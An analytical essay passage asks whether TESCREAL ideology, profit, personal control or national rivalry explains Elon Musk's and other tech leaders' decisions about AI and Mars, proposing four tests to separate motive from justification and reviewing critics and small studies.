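Gebru and Torres apply the TESCREAL label to people who want opposite things. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares two of them, Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the rationalist community. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to build an AGI that wouldn't wipe out humanity, and wants to halt AI research indefinitely. Andreessen thinks that delay kills people AI could have saved.

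Torres replies that accelerationists and "doomers" both hope for digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

Brennan agrees that they share important premises. A medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would notice how much they had in common, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders. He would need the idea of liberal democracy to follow their conversation, but it wouldn't help him guess which of them wanted to cut taxes. Similarly, TESCREAL may help outsiders understand why people in Silicon Valley argue about AI as they do, without predicting whether a particular person will build it or try to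 stop it. Knowing how dangerous that person thinks AI is would be more useful for that prediction.

Torres's position supports Brennan here. Torres, a harsh critic of longtermism, favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. One of the most prominent people in the bundle wants much the same policy.

Gebru might reply that the warnings have sped up the race, since fear of someone else's AGI led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic. That is true of those companies, and it is a serious charge against people who thought they could make AI safer by building it. It doesn't apply to the longtermists who have tried to slow everyone down. Brennan also points out that people accept some of these ideas but not others. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman, and some people who work on preventing engineered plagues also give a fifth of their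 salary to buy malaria nets.

### Prophets and oligarchs

Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a professor of religion at Wesleyan University, thinks the space billionaires sound like "old-fashioned prophets". In *Astrotopia*, she describes their story as one in which the end is near, the Earth is not our true home, and those who follow the prophet will reach a better land where their descendants can endure forever. She compares this story with the Bible and Puritan sermons. Wesleyan University's *New Book Explores Corporate Space Race* (2023) adds that the men offering to save humanity might make "a tidy profit" along the way.

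The comparison explains why the mission can inspire people in a way that cheaper satellite internet can't. It fits Musk's talk of a closing window better than his cheerful 2007 interview. It fits Bezos less well, since he wants to protect the Earth.

A story that resembles a religious one can also be true. An astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for Earth, for example, would have to announce a coming disaster and ask people to follow her advice. Torres calls TESCREAL a secular religion. Brennan makes the related point that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and sees nothing sinister in that. Any resemblance between Musk's mission and a religion is therefore weak evidence about whether he believes in it. He could be sincere and still get rich from it.

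The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker is more dismissive in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. According to Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars* (2025), he thinks these billionaires have little relevant expertise and little besides money to support their arguments. This is a reason to doubt that a Mars city would work, but people often act on mistaken beliefs. Undark's review of the book (2025) describes Musk as "deadly serious" about colonising Mars.

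Becker's other claim is about motive. According to the publisher's blurb on Moon Travel Guides' page for *More Everything Forever*, Silicon Valley's obsessions with escaping death, building AI and limitless growth are about "oligarchic power, not preparing for the future". If that is right, Gebru and Torres overstate the influence of the ideas, because the billionaires would want power whatever philosophy was available to defend it.

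### Profit, control and country

Profit and competition explain much of the AI race without any appeal to philosophy. Google and Meta had large businesses that a better AI could strengthen or destroy, so they had good reason to build it whatever their leaders thought about settling other galaxies. Profit also explains why SpaceX rents chips to its rivals. It explains less well why Musk started a rocket company in 2002, when he could have found many safer ways to make money.

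The desire for personal control explains Musk's demand for a majority stake in OpenAI and the votes he holds at SpaceX. But a founder may also want control to protect a mission, so seeking control doesn't show on its own why he wants it.

National rivalry matters more to governments. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a widespread "common sense" that AI is inevitable and that the United States needs it for prosperity and global dominance. That belief helps AI companies get support and makes officials reluctant to slow them down. It explains less about the decisions of Musk, who has usually named American companies as the rivals he wants to beat.

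The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff offer a different kind of explanation in *Muskism*, published in April 2026. They take their title from *Fordism*, the name for the economic order of mass production that Henry Ford came to represent. The Kirkus Reviews review of the book contrasts Fordism, which spread its gains widely, with Muskism, which brings wealth to a few and lets one man's companies dominate space, online speech and communications. Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power* describes Muskism as a system that promises people freedom through innovation while making them more dependent on private companies.

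Penguin, one of the book's publishers, says that Musk doesn't hold "a coherent set of beliefs" and that his life could be called "one long improvisation". On this account, his philosophy would not explain his decisions. The description fits his choices to put the Moon ahead of Mars and to rent computers to competitors, but it fits much less well with his interest in Mars, which has lasted for more than twenty years.

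City Journal complains that the book makes Musk's success look like the result of rhetoric and luck instead of skill. Jacobin, in a mixed review that Book Marks excerpts, wanted more about the institutions that allowed him to flourish. Both complaints matter here because an explanation based on large historical forces must still account for why Musk, rather than another rich man in California, built reusable rockets.

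### Four tests

A belief can play three roles in a decision. It is a *motive* if the person would have chosen differently without it. It is a *justification* if the person would have made the same choice without it and uses it to defend that choice, perhaps sincerely. It is a means of *recruitment* if it attracts staff, customers or investors, whether or not the leader holds it.

Gebru sometimes describes a justification when she is arguing for a motive. She says longtermism suits billionaires because it doesn't require them to give up their wealth for people alive now. Under it, she says, they are important enough to save humanity, and racial discrimination in a factory is a small concern by comparison. That would explain why a billionaire likes longtermism, but he could like it without changing any of his plans.

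Four questions help to separate motive from the other roles.

| Question | If the belief is the motive | If profit or control is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | The belief | The business |
| Has he accepted large costs? | Yes, even in money or control | Only where he expected to gain |
| When did his AI policy change? | When his view of the danger changed | When his position in the industry changed |
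| Who acts alike? | People with the same belief | People with similar businesses |

According to Wikipedia's *SpaceX Mars colonization program*, Musk had expressed interest in Mars missions and briefly sat on the board of the Mars Society, which campaigns for settlement, before he founded SpaceX. The argument about consciousness came later, so it is better evidence of how he came to explain SpaceX than of why he started it.

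Musk's stated beliefs about AI came before some of the related business decisions, but not clearly before all of them. He warned about AI before he helped found OpenAI, and he spoke of wanting digital consciousness before he founded xAI. But SpaceX made AI central to its case for settling space only around the time it bought an AI company.

SpaceX is the best evidence that Musk will bear costs for his beliefs. He put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX in its early years, and nearly lost the company when its first three launches failed. It has since made him enormously rich, but he couldn't have counted on that, and a person who cared only about returns would probably have stopped sooner.

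There is much less evidence that Musk has made large sacrifices to make AI safer. His 2015 gift and his support for California's safety bill are some evidence, but in 2017 he withheld new money from OpenAI when he couldn't control it. According to Brockman, Musk was saving his fortune for Mars, which suggests that Mars motivated him more than AI safety did. In 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but didn't promise to admit outside evaluators. His team also accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention, a mistake that someone anxious about threats to civilisation should have taken more care to avoid.

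The third test is harder to apply because a person can change policies while keeping the same goal, as a driver heading home takes another road when the first one is closed. Applying the test therefore requires knowing what had changed each time Musk changed course.

Gebru thinks Musk has been perfectly consistent: whenever he can't control a company that is trying to build AGI, he warns of an apocalypse and then starts his own company. He did so after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and again in 2023, after Microsoft had put large sums into OpenAI. She exaggerates when she says he announced xAI the day after the pause letter, though he had set up the company that same month. Although Gebru co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, she attributes Musk's changes of course to a desire for control rather than to ideology.

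Her explanation fits the dates well, but so does sincere fear of careless competitors, since someone with that fear would also be most alarmed when a competitor was winning. We could tell the two explanations apart if xAI took a clear lead. Someone who feared unsafe AI would still support limits that held xAI back, while someone who mainly wanted control would lose interest in them.

Musk's belief has also changed. He used to speak mostly of saving humans, but as more of his business moved into AI, he began to count digital minds too. Since the belief has expanded to cover what he now sells, it is at least partly a justification, though he may also have changed his mind for good reasons, because AI has improved enormously.

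The evidence that the belief drives the decisions is weakest on the fourth test. Tallinn shares Musk's fear of AI and has consistently argued for slowing down, while Bezos doesn't share it and has built much the same set of companies as Musk. Having similar businesses predicts similar behaviour better than sharing a philosophy does.

Adding each person's estimate of the danger improves the prediction for Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but not for Musk, who thinks the danger is considerable and builds AI anyway. His conduct makes sense only if he also believes that the world is safer when he is the one building it, which is the belief that benefits him most. The founders of other AI companies believe the same about themselves.

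### What researchers have counted

It is easy to choose dates and anecdotes that suit a theory. Researchers have tried to study technology leaders more systematically, but little of their work bears directly on Musk's motives.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, comes closest to testing what AI leaders believe as a group. He listed 19 powerful executives and investors, including Musk, and collected 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters. He chose 14 of these, two by each of seven people, and coded their sentences for excessive faith in technology. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer both promised an almost utopian future and treated technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress.

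That supports Gebru and Torres's claim that utopian hopes are common among people who direct AI. But the leaders differed widely. Andreessen was overwhelmingly enthusiastic, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Pérez-Urbina also observes that longtermism can lead people either to warn about AI or to treat building AGI as necessary. This is close to Brennan's objection.

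The texts became more polarised, and on the whole more enthusiastic, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. This could be because financial interests shaped what people wrote, or because people were impressed by what the new models could do. Two texts per person are too few to tell. Pérez-Urbina warns that his scores don't measure what anyone really believes. None of the 14 texts is by Musk, because the study left out short posts and most spoken remarks, and he had published nothing that qualified.

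For *Cutting out the middleman* (2026), two people sorted Musk's posts about the media into eight themes, such as censorship, bias and the promotion of X. They agreed 83 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Researchers could use the same method on his statements about Mars and AI, and check whether he mentions consciousness more often just before he raises money or faces a tax. That would help show when he uses the belief as a justification.

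*Outer Space as Political Space* (Klingberg, 2026), a master's thesis on Musk and Bezos, comes closer to answering this question. It compares texts from 2016 to 2026 and finds that Musk's moved from technological libertarianism towards neo-reactionary ideas, which are hostile to liberal democracy. If this reading is right, he kept the goal of settling space while his politics changed. We would expect that if he held the goal deeply, but it also shows that the same goal can be used in very different political arguments.

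Surveys of people who work on AI don't settle the question either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that 77 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Concern about catastrophe therefore seems too common to identify believers in TESCREAL and too vague to predict what people will do. The statements were also about AGI rather than people's reasons for choosing their jobs.

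### Who joins the mission

The role of these beliefs in recruitment is the easiest to see but among the hardest to measure. SpaceX used the phrase "light of consciousness" in its investor prospectus, and Musk invoked it when he told his staff to win at AI. Young and Docherty's *An anticipatory regime of multiplanetary life* describes how regularly SpaceX's press releases make headlines, publicity that most companies would have to buy.

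Not everyone in Musk's audience is convinced. Another master's thesis, *Imagining a Multiplanetary Future*, examined 151 of his tweets from 2011 to 2022 and 145,115 tweets that quoted them, an average of about 960 each. Supporters thought life had to spread beyond Earth to survive in the long run, while opponents thought living within the Earth's limits should come first. Musk can clearly get people to argue about Mars, but arguing online takes far less commitment than moving to Texas to build rockets.

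Better evidence would come from asking SpaceX's engineers how much pay they would give up to work on Mars missions, or from checking whether more of them left after Musk put the Moon first. Investors' choices are even harder to interpret, since someone who bought shares because of Mars paid the same price as someone who wanted the income from Anthropic's rent.

A belief that began as a recruiting pitch can also start to influence decisions. If many of SpaceX's best engineers joined to help settle Mars, Musk has a practical reason to keep working on it even when data centres pay better, because some of those engineers could leave if he stopped. He would have this reason even if he no longer believed in the mission.
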